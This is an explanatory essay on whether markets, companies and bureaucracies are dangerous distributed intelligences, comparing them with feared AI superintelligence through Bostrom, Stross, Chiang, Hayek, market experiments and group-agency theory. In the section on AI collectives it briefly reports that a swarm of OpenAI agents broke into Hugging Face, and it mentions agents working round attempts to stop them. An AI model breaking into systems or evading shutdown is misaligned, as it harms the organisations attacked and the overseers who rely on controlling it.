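# When a distributed non-human intelligence counts as dangerous: markets, bureaucracies and AI systems

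## Why do some people say that dangerous non-human intelligences already exist?

People who say that dangerous non-human intelligences already exist mostly mean markets, companies and state bureaucracies. They argue that these systems solve problems no single person could solve and pursue aims that hurt people, which is roughly what other writers fear from a future artificial intelligence (AI). Critics reply that a company is a poor model for a machine far cleverer than any human. The debate has run in blog posts, talks and magazine essays since at least the early 2010s, and it reached the journal *Science* in 2025. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same few words in different senses.

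### What the words mean

A common working definition of intelligence is the ability to reach goals in many situations. A chess program that can only play chess has little of it, however well it plays. Distributed intelligence is problem-solving by many interacting parts, none of which holds the whole problem or answer. The usual example is the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of prices, which the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) retells with car batteries in *Shoggoths amongst us*. A battery maker needs to know what lithium costs but not how it is mined, and the carmaker needs only the price of the battery. Through prices, knowledge about mines and chemistry guides production even though nobody has all of it.

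Superintelligence is a much stronger term. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used it for an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, but not a company or the scientific community. He wrote that these are not intellects and that in many fields they do worse than one human brain. His example was that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, which shows only that it falls short in some fields, not that it isn't an intellect. He did not explain there why a company is not an intellect when a network of computers could be one, and much of the later disagreement is about that question.

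In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* Bostrom distinguished three forms, which a reading group's notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, summarise:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster.
- A quality superintelligence manages intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people manage tasks that other animals cannot.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that split into parts which can run side by side, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better.

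Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence excludes all existing companies and states, even though they seem to be natural candidates. According to the reference entry *Collective superintelligence*, he requires that a system's overall performance, across many very general domains, far exceed that of any current cognitive system. Today's organisations are themselves current cognitive systems, so none of them can meet this condition, whatever it achieves. The threshold also changes with time. Humanity's collective problem-solving has grown enormously, and an observer from 1700 who applied the same condition might well have called the present world economy superintelligent. Someone who says that the economy is already superintelligent has therefore usually changed the comparison standard, meaning what a system is measured against. The standard can be an average person, the best person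 or the best existing organisation, and the verdict on a large company depends heavily on which is used.

### From the artificial man to "slow AI"

Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as an artificial man, which natural men make for their own protection. Recent writers add the vocabulary of computer science. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers applied it most literally, in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). He took his definition of an agent from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which counts anything that one can view as sensing its environment and acting on it. He described a corporation as such an agent, with goals, plans and resources. In his account, some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its staff. It reasons through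 business processes, or when one employee proposes something and others check it against the firm's priorities. Kuipers put unions, governments and churches in the same genus.

The textbook definition of an agent is loose enough to include a thermostat, so meeting it shows little about a company. Kuipers's better evidence is that Apple forced out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which it could not have done if the company and its founder were the same agent. One could also describe the episode as some managers defeating another. Kuipers accepted this, but replied that companies make decisions through such contests, much as competing signals between neurons determine which one fires.

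He thought corporations were probably not conscious, though, and said they have no conscience or imagination. He judged the risk of a robot takeover very small, but saw the growing wealth and political influence of companies as a threat of subjugation rather than extinction, and compared the human position to that of the chicken or the dairy cow. He did not think this future inevitable, because he read the law as allowing a company to weigh the interests of workers and neighbours as well as those of shareholders.

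The novelist Charles Stross popularised the idea in *Dude, you broke the Future!* (2017), a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He argued that artificial intelligence arrived sometime between 1553 and 1844 in the form of corporations, which he called "very old, very slow" AIs. In 1844 a British act let people register a company for a fee, where founders had previously needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. Stross compared companies to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that turns all the metal in the solar system into paperclips because making them is its only goal and that goal sets no limit. A company may exist to provide cars, beer or life insurance, but whatever its stated goal, it must bring in revenue or it will go bust or be taken over by a larger firm. On this account, companies pursue revenue even if nobody in them is greedy or cruel, because the firms that neglect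 it do not last. Few of the others last long either. By Stross's figures, the typical life of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, published the same month, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) used the comparison to criticize people who worry about AI. He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that a machine able to outthink humanity could not step back and ask whether its plan was a good one, as most adults have done. He called this ability insight and argued that corporations already act without it. The people who run them presumably have insight, but the market does not reward them for using it. He concluded that the machine technologists had imagined was really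 their own form of capitalism, which they had failed to recognize. Cory Doctorow grouped himself with Chiang and Stross in Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017).

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered Chiang a few weeks later, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted the comparison and wrote that companies, evolution and electoral politics are all optimisers, processes that push towards one measure of success, and that a future AI might be another. But he denied that this likeness counts against the possibility of such an AI. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that fusion plants are impossible. He also pointed out that the worry about superintelligence started with Bostrom in Oxford and the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and reached the Silicon Valley billionaires later.

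Alexander seems plainly right that the psychology of the worriers does not settle anything about machines. But his reply does not answer Chiang's charge against companies, as several of his readers pointed out in the comments. Chiang could be right that capitalism does what people fear from AI even if he is wrong that AI will not do it too. His one direct argument about machines was that the notion of superintelligence is so vague that one could as easily picture a harmless mathematician absorbed in theorems. This offers little reassurance, since the fear does not require every possible superintelligence to be dangerous.

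### Technologies instead of minds

Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reached a similar-sounding conclusion in a June 2023 essay in *The Economist*, which Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence* quotes at length. They started from an internet joke that depicts a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, behind a smiling mask. Farrell and Shalizi replied that people have lived among shoggoths for two centuries: the market system, bureaucracy and electoral democracy. They said the "Singularity", the moment when inhuman intelligence is supposed to transform the world, had already happened with the industrial revolution.

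In his longer version, Farrell wrote that none of these systems is "actually intelligent", or able to make choices on its own behalf, so he isn't claiming that superintelligences already exist. The systems process knowledge on a scale that no individual can follow, and they show collective tendencies that nobody in particular wants. The danger he described doesn't require a mind, and there is no one inside the system who could care when people lose their jobs to a change in prices or an official rule puts them in the wrong category.

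*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) makes the full argument. Large societies depend on devices that reduce unmanageable amounts of information to something people can use. Prices, election results and figures for gross domestic product all do this, and all lose detail, sometimes disastrously. Before 2008, central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the trouble was building up. The paper argues that large models do the same for culture recorded in text and images. They estimate which sequences of words are probable and generate new ones, so a person who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. An intelligent agent, by contrast, perceives a changing world, builds models of it, revises them on new evidence, and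 sets itself new goals. The paper holds that more data and computing power will not turn large models into agents of this kind.

The authors did not mean to play AI down. Markets and bureaucracies remade the world in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so placing AI in the same family raises the possible stakes. The weak step in their argument is the claim about more data and computing power. They based it on "hallucination", the tendency of models to make up facts, which they attributed to models having no conception of truth. But an agent can produce unreliable output, as people do. The authors also granted that an artificial system could in principle acquire the missing abilities. Developers now run models as AI agents, with tools and memory, that carry out tasks over many steps and adjust to what happens along the way, which is at least a move towards the abilities the authors listed.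 Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, nevertheless maintained that it is a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (September 2025), the economic historian Brad DeLong added corporations, professions and ideologies to the same list of "slow-AI" systems. He credited the Manhattan Project less to individual genius than to a well-designed network of laboratories, procurement offices and military commands. Unlike Farrell and Shalizi, he tentatively suggested that the newest of these systems are no longer slow and may become autonomous.

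### Who holds what

Kuipers, Stross, Chiang and Doctorow argue that large companies already behave the way people fear intelligent machines would, and are causing harm now. Farrell and Shalizi agree about the harm but deny that an intelligence is causing it.

Others accept that organisations are capable but think comparing them with superintelligence is misleading. They include Yudkowsky, who compared companies with superintelligences in an essay on the website Arbital, and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The introductory site AISafety.info makes the case using Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A company comes closest to the collective form, because it can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. It lacks superhuman speed, because no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. It also lacks superhuman quality,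 because ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity as Einstein did. The claim about physicists is an untested guess, but the point about speed is hard to dispute.

Another objection, from a reader of Language Log, is that markets and bureaucracies would cease to exist without humans, whereas the AI that people fear would not need humans. Kuipers's dairy cow analogy implies the same dependence, since a farmer keeps the herd alive. States have killed a great many of their own subjects despite depending on them, but dependence gives even a ruthless company a reason not to kill everyone, which a machine that could maintain itself would lack.

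The remaining position, which has fewer declared supporters, is that groups of AI agents are the first real case of a dangerous distributed intelligence. DeLong comes close to it, and Richard Ngo wrote an essay called "AGIs as collectives" in 2020 (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's). Much of the reasoning follows from advantages that Bostrom listed for digital minds. According to *Superintelligence 5*, software can run on components millions of times faster than neurons, and its owners can copy it at will. The copies could share goals, and in some designs they could share memories as well. A group of them might have the breadth of a company without the slow meetings and divided loyalties. But *Superintelligence 5* also notes that human groups often do well because their members know different things and approach problems differently, and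 a thousand copies of one model may have little of that variety. In July 2026, by OpenAI's account, a swarm of its own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which gave both sides an actual event to argue over.

### Three questions under one name

Whether something is a dangerous intelligence depends on three questions: how capable it is, whether it is one agent, and whether it is dangerous. An agent here is a system that chooses actions for their effects and would choose differently if the effects were different. Answering one of the three questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but chooses nothing, a firm of two partners may well be an agent but no smarter than the partners, and a housing market can ruin thousands of families without having any aim.

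Separating the questions shows that the disagreements are in unexpected places. Kuipers and Farrell both regard corporate and market power as a serious danger and disagree only about agency. In his 1998 sentence, Bostrom denies that companies are intellects or have broad ability, but he doesn't address whether they are dangerous. AISafety.info argues about capability and then concludes that AI could bring challenges that companies never posed. That conclusion needs a further step, because the damage an organisation can do also depends on what it has access to, and a slow, mediocre one with an army can do more than a brilliant one with access to nothing.

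Stross's talk shows how easily evidence for agency and evidence for danger can concern different entities. He bases his case for agency on company law, which makes each firm a legal person with its own goals. As evidence of danger, he cites about one and a quarter million deaths a year on the world's roads, but he says the car industry alone does not explain them. His explanation also includes oil, road building, accident insurance and the rest of what he called an ecosystem. That ecosystem has no charter or board, and no court has ever treated it as a person.

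## Are markets, companies and bureaucracies more intelligent than any person?

Markets, companies and bureaucracies are clearly more intelligent than any person on some tasks, but on others they do no better than their best member, or do worse. Markets are good at combining facts that thousands of people hold separately, and companies are good at work that they can divide among people. Neither helps much when one mind has to grasp the whole problem. The evidence about markets is firmer, because economists have tested them with experiments and price records, whereas the claims about companies rest mostly on examples.

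### How a price gathers scattered knowledge

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) makes the classic argument for markets. Hayek argued that the knowledge a central planning board would need to run an economy does not exist in any one place, in reply to economists who thought such a board could work. Much of this knowledge concerns temporary local circumstances. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Statistics lose this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in place and quality.

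Hayek used tin to show how prices get round the problem. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal.

1. The few people who know about the change act on it. They offer more for tin from other sources, and the price rises.
2. Other users of tin see only that it has become dearer. Those who can easily do with less of it cut back, and those who can't pay more.
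3. Some users switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become dearer too, so the people who use those economise or look for substitutes in turn.
4. The effect spreads to everything made of tin or of its substitutes, until tens of thousands of people have adjusted.

Nobody has given an order, and most of those people never learn whether a mine closed or a new use appeared. They don't need to, because the right response is the same in both cases.

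Hayek's claim is about access to facts, not reasoning power. He allowed that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same solution as a market, but he thought even this mind would have to give each resource something like a price, because it could not rework the whole plan after every small change. He claimed only that people in a market adjust in the right direction, not that they adjust perfectly. So a market allocates resources better than any person could mainly because no person could receive all the facts.

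That may be changing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can turn much local knowledge into data that a head office can use. A shopkeeper once knew his customers' tastes better than a distant executive could, but Walmart can now analyse detailed sales records from its stores at its headquarters. Their model has a head office and two local managers. If the managers cannot pass on what they know, the business always does better when they control their own shops. If they can, central control is better whenever

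λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is the factor by which the yield from a manager's effort rises when head office directs both shops together, and α is the fraction of her usual yield that she could achieve without head office. If α is one fifth, central control is better once joint direction raises the yield by more than 60 per cent. The model is mostly about incentives, though, and does not test whether any real head office could match a market.

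### Markets under test

If prices work as Hayek described, traders might not need to be clever. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested this by replacing human traders with programs that made random bids and offers in a double auction, where buyers and sellers all call out prices and a deal follows when a bid meets an offer. The programs' only restriction was a budget rule that stopped sellers from selling below cost and buyers from paying more than the good was worth to them. With this rule, the auctions came close to 100 per cent efficiency, meaning that the traders achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade.

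A small example shows why random bidding does so well. Suppose a seller's cost is $4, and the good is worth $10 to one buyer and $5 to another. If the first buyer gets it, the total gain is $6 at any price, because the price only determines how she and the seller divide that sum. A random price therefore doesn't reduce the total. The total falls to $1 if the second buyer gets the good, but this is less likely because the second buyer's random bids never go above $5, while the first buyer's go up to $10. If each makes one bid, the first buyer's is higher three times out of four.

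The result supports the idea that a system can solve a problem that none of its parts is trying to solve. It is much weaker evidence of a powerful intelligence, because a problem that random bidding can solve was not very hard once the rules were in place. The budget rule also gives the programs some good sense, since it stops them from ever trading at a loss, which people sometimes do. *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* reports that prices were significantly more volatile than with human traders. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeated the experiment and got the same results, but found that they depended crucially on a subtle assumption about the auction's rules.

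Gode and Sunder's traders had nothing to predict, whereas orange-juice traders have to anticipate the weather. Roll (1984), in *Orange Juice and Weather*, chose the orange-juice market for a test because more than 98 per cent of America's frozen concentrated orange juice came from the area around Orlando, Florida, where a freeze damages the crop and raises the price of juice. Roll compared National Weather Service temperature forecasts with price movements in juice futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date. The price movements were related to errors that later came to light in the forecasts. *Can orange juice help forecast the weather?*, by Vaughan Williams, explains that if the price of juice rose over the day, one could improve the official temperature forecast by lowering it. Roll told a newspaper that the traders had their own meteorologists and more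 to gain from being right.

So the price contained information that a large public agency had missed. But the traders could also read the agency's forecasts, and without them the market might have been much less accurate. *Do Asset Prices Reflect Fundamentals?* (Boudoukh, Richardson and colleagues, 2003) reports that temperature surprises explained only 1 to 4 per cent of the variation in Roll's prices. Several economists later cited this weak relation as a sign that the market moves for no good reason, although Roll had not said so.

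Boudoukh and his colleagues found a better explanation in how oranges respond to cold. A sudden drop from 80 to 50 degrees Fahrenheit does them no harm, but a drop from 30 to 25 can devastate the crop, so most weather surprises should not affect the price. Near or below freezing, temperature explained about half of the variation in prices. Freezing days made up only 4.5 per cent of winter days but accounted for two-thirds of the winter's price variation. This answers the charge that traders ignore the weather, but it doesn't show that they predict freezes much better than forecasters do, because prices can closely follow the weather even if traders can't predict it.

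One example is the stock market's reaction to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, followed the shares of the four main contractors that day: Rockwell (the shuttle and its main engines), Lockheed (ground support), Martin Marietta (the external fuel tank) and Morton Thiokol (the booster rockets). Morton Thiokol's shares closed down 11.9 per cent, more than six standard deviations from their average daily movement, while the other three fell 2.1 to 3.3 per cent. A presidential commission took more than four months to conclude that seals in Morton Thiokol's boosters had failed in the cold.

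Maloney and Mulherin write that the market identified the guilty firm within minutes, citing a trading halt. The shuttle exploded at 11:39, and at 11:52 the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in Morton Thiokol because sell orders had overwhelmed the buyers. The other three firms' shares continued to trade. When Morton Thiokol's shares next changed hands, at 12:36, they were 6 per cent below their level before the accident, but Martin Marietta's were down about 8 per cent, so anyone judging by prices alone would have blamed the fuel tank. Morton Thiokol's shares had fallen furthest only by one o'clock. An hour and twenty minutes is still remarkably quick, although the traders only had to bet on what went wrong, while the commission had to prove it.

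A blog post, *Efficient markets and Challenger* (2016), offers a more mundane explanation, that Morton Thiokol depended more on the shuttle than the other firms and so had more to lose from any delay. Another study of the accident, *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, gives this some support. It found that any wider effect on NASA's contractors was limited to those that earned more than 5 per cent of their revenue from the agency. But Maloney and Mulherin had already considered this explanation. Morton Thiokol made 18 per cent of its sales to NASA, against 9 to 12 per cent for the others, and they estimated that this greater dependence would explain a fall of about 4.5 per cent. The actual fall reduced the firm's value by about $200 million, close to their rough estimate of what the blame eventually cost it. Most of that cost was lost profit on a rocket contract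 for which it stopped bidding. This is a good answer to the blog post's explanation, but the evidence comes from one accident and four firms, and a blind guess would have had a one in four chance of picking the right firm.

It is also unclear how the information got into the price. Maloney and Mulherin found no sales by Morton Thiokol's senior insiders that day, and everyone who sold its shares before the halt together avoided only about $114,000 in losses. A trader who bought the three innocent firms' shares as they fell would have made about half a per cent by the close, less than the market as a whole rose. The source of the information matters to the claim that markets are intelligent. If many traders each had a fragment of the explanation, the market solved a problem that none of them could have solved, but if one engineer told one broker about the seals, it only passed on what somebody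 already knew.

People inside the shuttle programme knew about the problem with the seals. A NASA analyst had warned about them in July 1985, and on the morning of the Challenger launch Morton Thiokol's own engineers recommended a postponement because of the cold. The launch went ahead, and the commission faulted the chain of command at both the company and the agency. Between them, the company and the agency had the crucial information, but they made a worse decision than a handful of their own employees would have made.

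### What organisations gain from dividing work

The fullest comparison of companies with a superintelligence is Yudkowsky's Arbital essay, *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. It distinguishes tasks that many people can work on in parallel from tasks that they can't. Designing an airliner is the first kind, because different teams can work on the wings, engines and landing gear at the same time, provided they agree on how the parts fit together. The best aircraft Boeing can design is therefore likely to be far better than anything one Boeing engineer could design alone.

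The essay's contrasting example is a company the size of Microsoft trying to play the board game Go in 2010. The company could let its strongest player choose the moves, but it probably couldn't play much better than that person, so it would lose to the world champion. The value of a move depends on the whole board, so a firm can't give each corner to a separate department and add up the results.

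Yudkowsky's real example is the 1999 internet chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat the public, who chose their moves by vote. The result fits the argument, but it shows only that the crowd was weaker than Kasparov in that game. To say that grouping people adds nothing at chess, one would need to know that the crowd was no stronger than its own best player.

In 2016 a company did beat one of the world's best Go players, using a program its staff had written. Writing such a program is more like designing an aircraft than playing Go, since people can divide up the programming, testing and hardware. A company may therefore be able to turn a task it can't divide into one it can. Whether this counts as the company's own intelligence depends on whether its computers are part of it. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a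 LessWrong post, argues that they are, and that the size of a human skull therefore doesn't limit what an organisation can work out. This seems right for a firm that owns and runs the machines. It also makes it much harder to compare the intelligence of companies with that of AI, since a company's intelligence can then include its AI.

There is a simple limit on how much time a group can save. Suppose that a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in sequence, each step waiting for the one before, and that *n* people can share the rest equally. As a proportion of the time that one person would take, the job then lasts

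*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*.

If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, a thousand people finish in about 10.1 per cent of the time one person would need, and a million people finish barely any sooner. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It leaves out the time people spend in meetings or waiting for answers, so real groups do worse.

### Do groups have a general ability?

Aircraft and Go are single tasks, but intelligence ordinarily means doing well at many. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number, the general factor, which usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the differences between people's scores. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups.

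In the first study by Woolley and her colleagues, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over scarce resources. One factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the differences between groups, and the next largest for 18 per cent. Each group then played draughts against a computer. A group's *c* score predicted its result fairly well (the correlation was 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match). Neither the average intelligence of its members nor the intelligence of its cleverest member was a significant predictor.

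The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and found almost the same pattern, with an architectural design problem in place of draughts. Among 63 people who attempted the problem alone, the more intelligent did better, but the average intelligence of a group's members again did not significantly predict how well the group did. Across the two studies, *c* had a correlation of only 0.15 with average intelligence, compared with 0.26 for how well members could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes. In the groups that wore recording badges, *c* was lower where a few people did most of the talking (a correlation of −0.41).

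*The Structure of Group Task Performance*, by the psychologists Credé and Howardson (2017), re-analysed the data and disputed that they support a general factor. According to the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé thinks that leadership, communication and decision-making skill all affect how well a team does, and that group work is too complex for one number to predict. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018). Evidence from online groups has not settled the question in favour of a general factor. Barlow, in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, concludes that these groups' performance depends more on the demands of the task and on how people communicate than on how intelligent they are.

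Some of the original figures give reason for doubt. In the first study, correlations between tasks ranged from 0.12 to 0.50, and a group's brainstorming score barely predicted its typing score. Forty groups is also a small sample for establishing the structure of an ability. But the dispute matters less here because *c* compares groups with other groups, so even a stable *c* in every group wouldn't show that three people together outperform one clever person. The more modest but useful finding is that how people work together seems to matter as well as who they are.

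### The rest of the checklist

Arbital's essay also considers whether companies have the other abilities that make a superintelligence worrying. Because they consist of people, companies can reason about almost any subject, form a picture of the world and deceive other people about it. But their serial speed, meaning how fast one step of thought can follow another, is no higher than their staff's.

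The essay calls a forecaster "epistemically efficient" relative to an observer if the observer can't tell whether any given forecast is too high or too low. The forecasts may still be wrong, but the observer does best to adopt them. The share price of a large company comes close to being efficient relative to most investors, but the company's own judgement does not. The essay points out that a firm's share price often falls sharply after it does something stupid, which means that outsiders saw a mistake the managers had missed. The same definition applies to Roll's result. If the price of juice could improve the official temperature forecast, the Weather Service was not epistemically efficient relative to the juice market.

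The essay makes an exception for the very few companies with a busy internal prediction market, where employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. It suggests that such markets may be rare because their forecasts often embarrass overconfident managers. This explanation is plausible, but the essay offers no evidence for it.

"Instrumentally efficient" is the equivalent term for strategy. A system is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't find a better way to reach the system's goals than the one the system is already using. A strong chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an amateur, who is almost certainly wrong when he thinks he has seen a better move. Yudkowsky says that companies are far from instrumentally efficient, since people often see a better strategy than the one a company is following, and companies are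 usually worse at strategy than their cleverest employee. He thinks this is because a market can combine many people's forecasts of near-term events, but nobody has found a comparable way to combine their strategic judgement.

Poor strategy is probably the most important item on the list, because it makes a system much easier to oppose, but it also has the least evidence behind it. In a firm of 50,000 people, somebody will always have favoured the plan that would have worked, if only by chance. To show that a company is a worse strategist than its cleverest employee, one would have to name the employee beforehand and track their advice for several years. Still, Morton Thiokol's engineers did advise against launching Challenger before the disaster, and they were right.

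The essay argues that companies show little interest in improving how they think, and couldn't improve it much if they tried, because most of their thinking happens in human brains that they can't redesign. More rules and procedures tend to slow them down. The LessWrong post counters that companies improve their thinking all the time by hiring analysts, buying computing power or paying for AI research. Readers of the post replied that organisations suffer from severely diminishing returns, so each extra person or machine adds less than the one before. Another reader pointed out that growth can continue despite diminishing returns, since people have faced them throughout history and still achieved a great deal. The post is more convincing than the essay about companies that build AI, because only they can redesign part of what they think with.

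### Can organisation add depth?

AISafety.info argued that companies aren't superintelligent because extra people add breadth but not speed or depth. A reader who commented on the article objected that this treats a group as a collection of separate minds, when a well-organised group can also pass work between its members. The reader saw no reason why clever enough organisation couldn't let a group think more deeply, or even faster, than any of its members can.

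The reader is right in principle about depth. People following written instructions can carry out any computation that a computer can. If a program could think more deeply than any human, a large enough crowd of clerks with the right instructions could produce the same thoughts without any of them understanding the result. But a step that takes a processor a billionth of a second would take a clerk several seconds, plus the time to hand the result to someone else. Because the process would be so much slower, the reader's suggestion that organisation might bring both depth and speed looks much weaker.

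In science, one person proves a result and others use it without having to rediscover it, so after a century the work has gone further than anybody could have taken it in one lifetime. Einstein took the geometry he needed for general relativity from earlier mathematicians. This gain in depth comes from organisation, since it relies on journals, teaching and the habit of checking one another's work. But someone still had to have the central idea, and there is no known way to divide that step among several people. The findings of Woolley and her colleagues are similarly mixed. Groups in which people took turns to speak scored higher, though this may be because groups that are already good at a task have more people with something to say.

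### More intelligent than whom?

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote about the risks of AI, and the LessWrong post's author discussed whether organisations count as intelligences. Muehlhauser said that a superhuman intelligence would have to be at least as good as people at just about every skill they use to reach their goals, including composing music and manipulating others. No company meets that standard. The author replied that only the skills an organisation's own goals require should count, since an oil company has no need to write symphonies.

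That reply sets the standard too low, since even a program that only plays chess would meet it. Applying Muehlhauser's standard to a whole economy doesn't show what the economy adds. The economy includes every composer and mathematician, so by definition it can't do worse than the best person at anything. A fairer test is whether the whole does better than its best member would alone.

A thousand engineers who work on an aircraft for five years put in 5,000 years of work, so part of Boeing's advantage over one engineer is extra labour. The gap would be much smaller if the engineer could live for 5,000 years and learn each speciality in turn. A longer life would not help one person match the tin market, because the shipper's knowledge of a half-empty steamer is useless a month later. In this respect, markets have a stronger claim than companies to do something no individual could.

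Almost any large company outperforms an average person at almost anything in its line of business. Whether companies and markets outperform the best person depends on the task. Companies are better at designing aircraft and markets are better at allocating tin, but a company without a computer could at best match its best player at Go, and it may do worse than its best member at strategy. Bostrom's "collective superintelligence" must by definition outperform the best existing organisations, so none of them qualifies. The closest of these cases is the juice market, which had a small advantage over the National Weather Service in predicting temperatures in one part of Florida, though its traders could start from the Service's own forecasts.

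## When do many parts count as one agent?

Many parts count as one agent when the whole, and not just its members, chooses actions for their effects. Most companies and government departments fit this description to some degree, and markets mostly don't. A set of AI agents may or may not fit it, depending on their instructions and how they share information. The question matters because people can bargain with an agent or deter it, but an agent may also notice an attempt to stop it and find a way round, which a housing market won't do even if it ruins many families.

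Researchers from different fields have proposed different tests. Philosophers look for judgements that belong to the group, computer scientists for a response to consequences, economists for consistent choices, and information theorists for knowledge that the members hold only jointly.

### Judgements of its own

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the best-known account of group agents in their book *Group Agency* (2011). *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) extended it to machines. An agent in List's sense has states that represent how things are (beliefs), states that represent how it would like things to be (goals), and the ability to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of those beliefs. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three conditions. On this account, an agent doesn't need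 a brain or consciousness.

A company's "beliefs" can't always be just shorthand for what its managers believe, though a sceptic will say they are. A court with three judges shows why. Suppose a man owes damages only if his contract forbade a certain act (*p*) and he did it (*q*).

| | *p*: the contract forbade it | *q*: he did it | *p* and *q*: he is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
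| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but a court that followed the majority on every question would not be. It would hold that the contract forbade the act, that the man did it, and that he is not liable. To avoid this, the court needs a procedure of its own. It can vote on the first two questions and work out the verdict from the results, or it can vote only on the verdict and leave the reasons open. The man is liable under the first procedure but not under the second, even though the judges' opinions are the same.

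Under the first procedure, the court holds the man liable although two of its three judges disagree. If liability also requires a third condition, *r*, the court can hold him liable even though all three judges think he isn't. This happens if A doubts only *p*, B only *q* and C only *r*, because each condition still has a two-to-one majority.

List cites mathematical results that generalise the example by showing that a group cannot, in general, stay consistent if it forms its view on each question only from its members' views on that question. In the table, one judge out of three thinks the man is liable, and the court that votes on *p* and *q* finds against him. If B and C had rejected both *p* and *q*, still only one judge would think him liable, but the court would find for him. The members' opinions still determine the group's opinion, but only when their opinions on all the questions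 are taken together.

This is good evidence that a group can hold a judgement that its members don't share. It doesn't show that the group has goals, and the members' own goals can still influence the group's judgement. For example, Judge B, who thinks the man should go free, can secure that verdict by voting no on *p* even though he believes *p*.

List makes a more general case for attributing goals to collectives. He argues that if people cannot explain a collective's behaviour without calling it an agent, they have provisional grounds for thinking it is one. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and scholars of international relations did the same with the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The pedestrians on a street don't qualify, and neither do workers on strike, because each worker still decides individually even though they act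 together. It is doubtful, however, that explanations of firms and states have to treat them as agents. A historian could explain the Cold War through the decisions of named people, at much greater length, and it is unclear what the longer account would leave out. The dispute continues in Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026), which contrasts List and Pettit's theory with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, in which individuals synchronise their intentions.

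For List, the practical issue is responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to an extent that seemed to match the harm. List's solution is to hold the company itself responsible. That may be good policy, but the case is odd evidence that the company was an agent, since its fault was that it hardly formed a judgement about safety at all.

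Bureaucracies are good candidates for counting as one agent. In a benefits office, one clerk may establish a claimant's age, another her income and a third where she lives. A written rule then determines from their findings whether she is entitled to benefits, so the office can reach a decision without anyone in it having an opinion on the question. The office also has a stated purpose and acts on its decisions by paying people. It is less clear whether the purpose belongs to the office or to the legislature that set it up.

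Markets have something like beliefs but nothing like goals. Suppose people can bet on a freeze in Florida, and also on a freeze followed by a doubling of the orange juice price. The second event can't be likelier than the first, so if the second bet costs more, a trader can sell it, buy the first and make a certain profit. Trades like this correct the prices. But no part of the market represents a preferred outcome for Florida's weather or the orange harvest.

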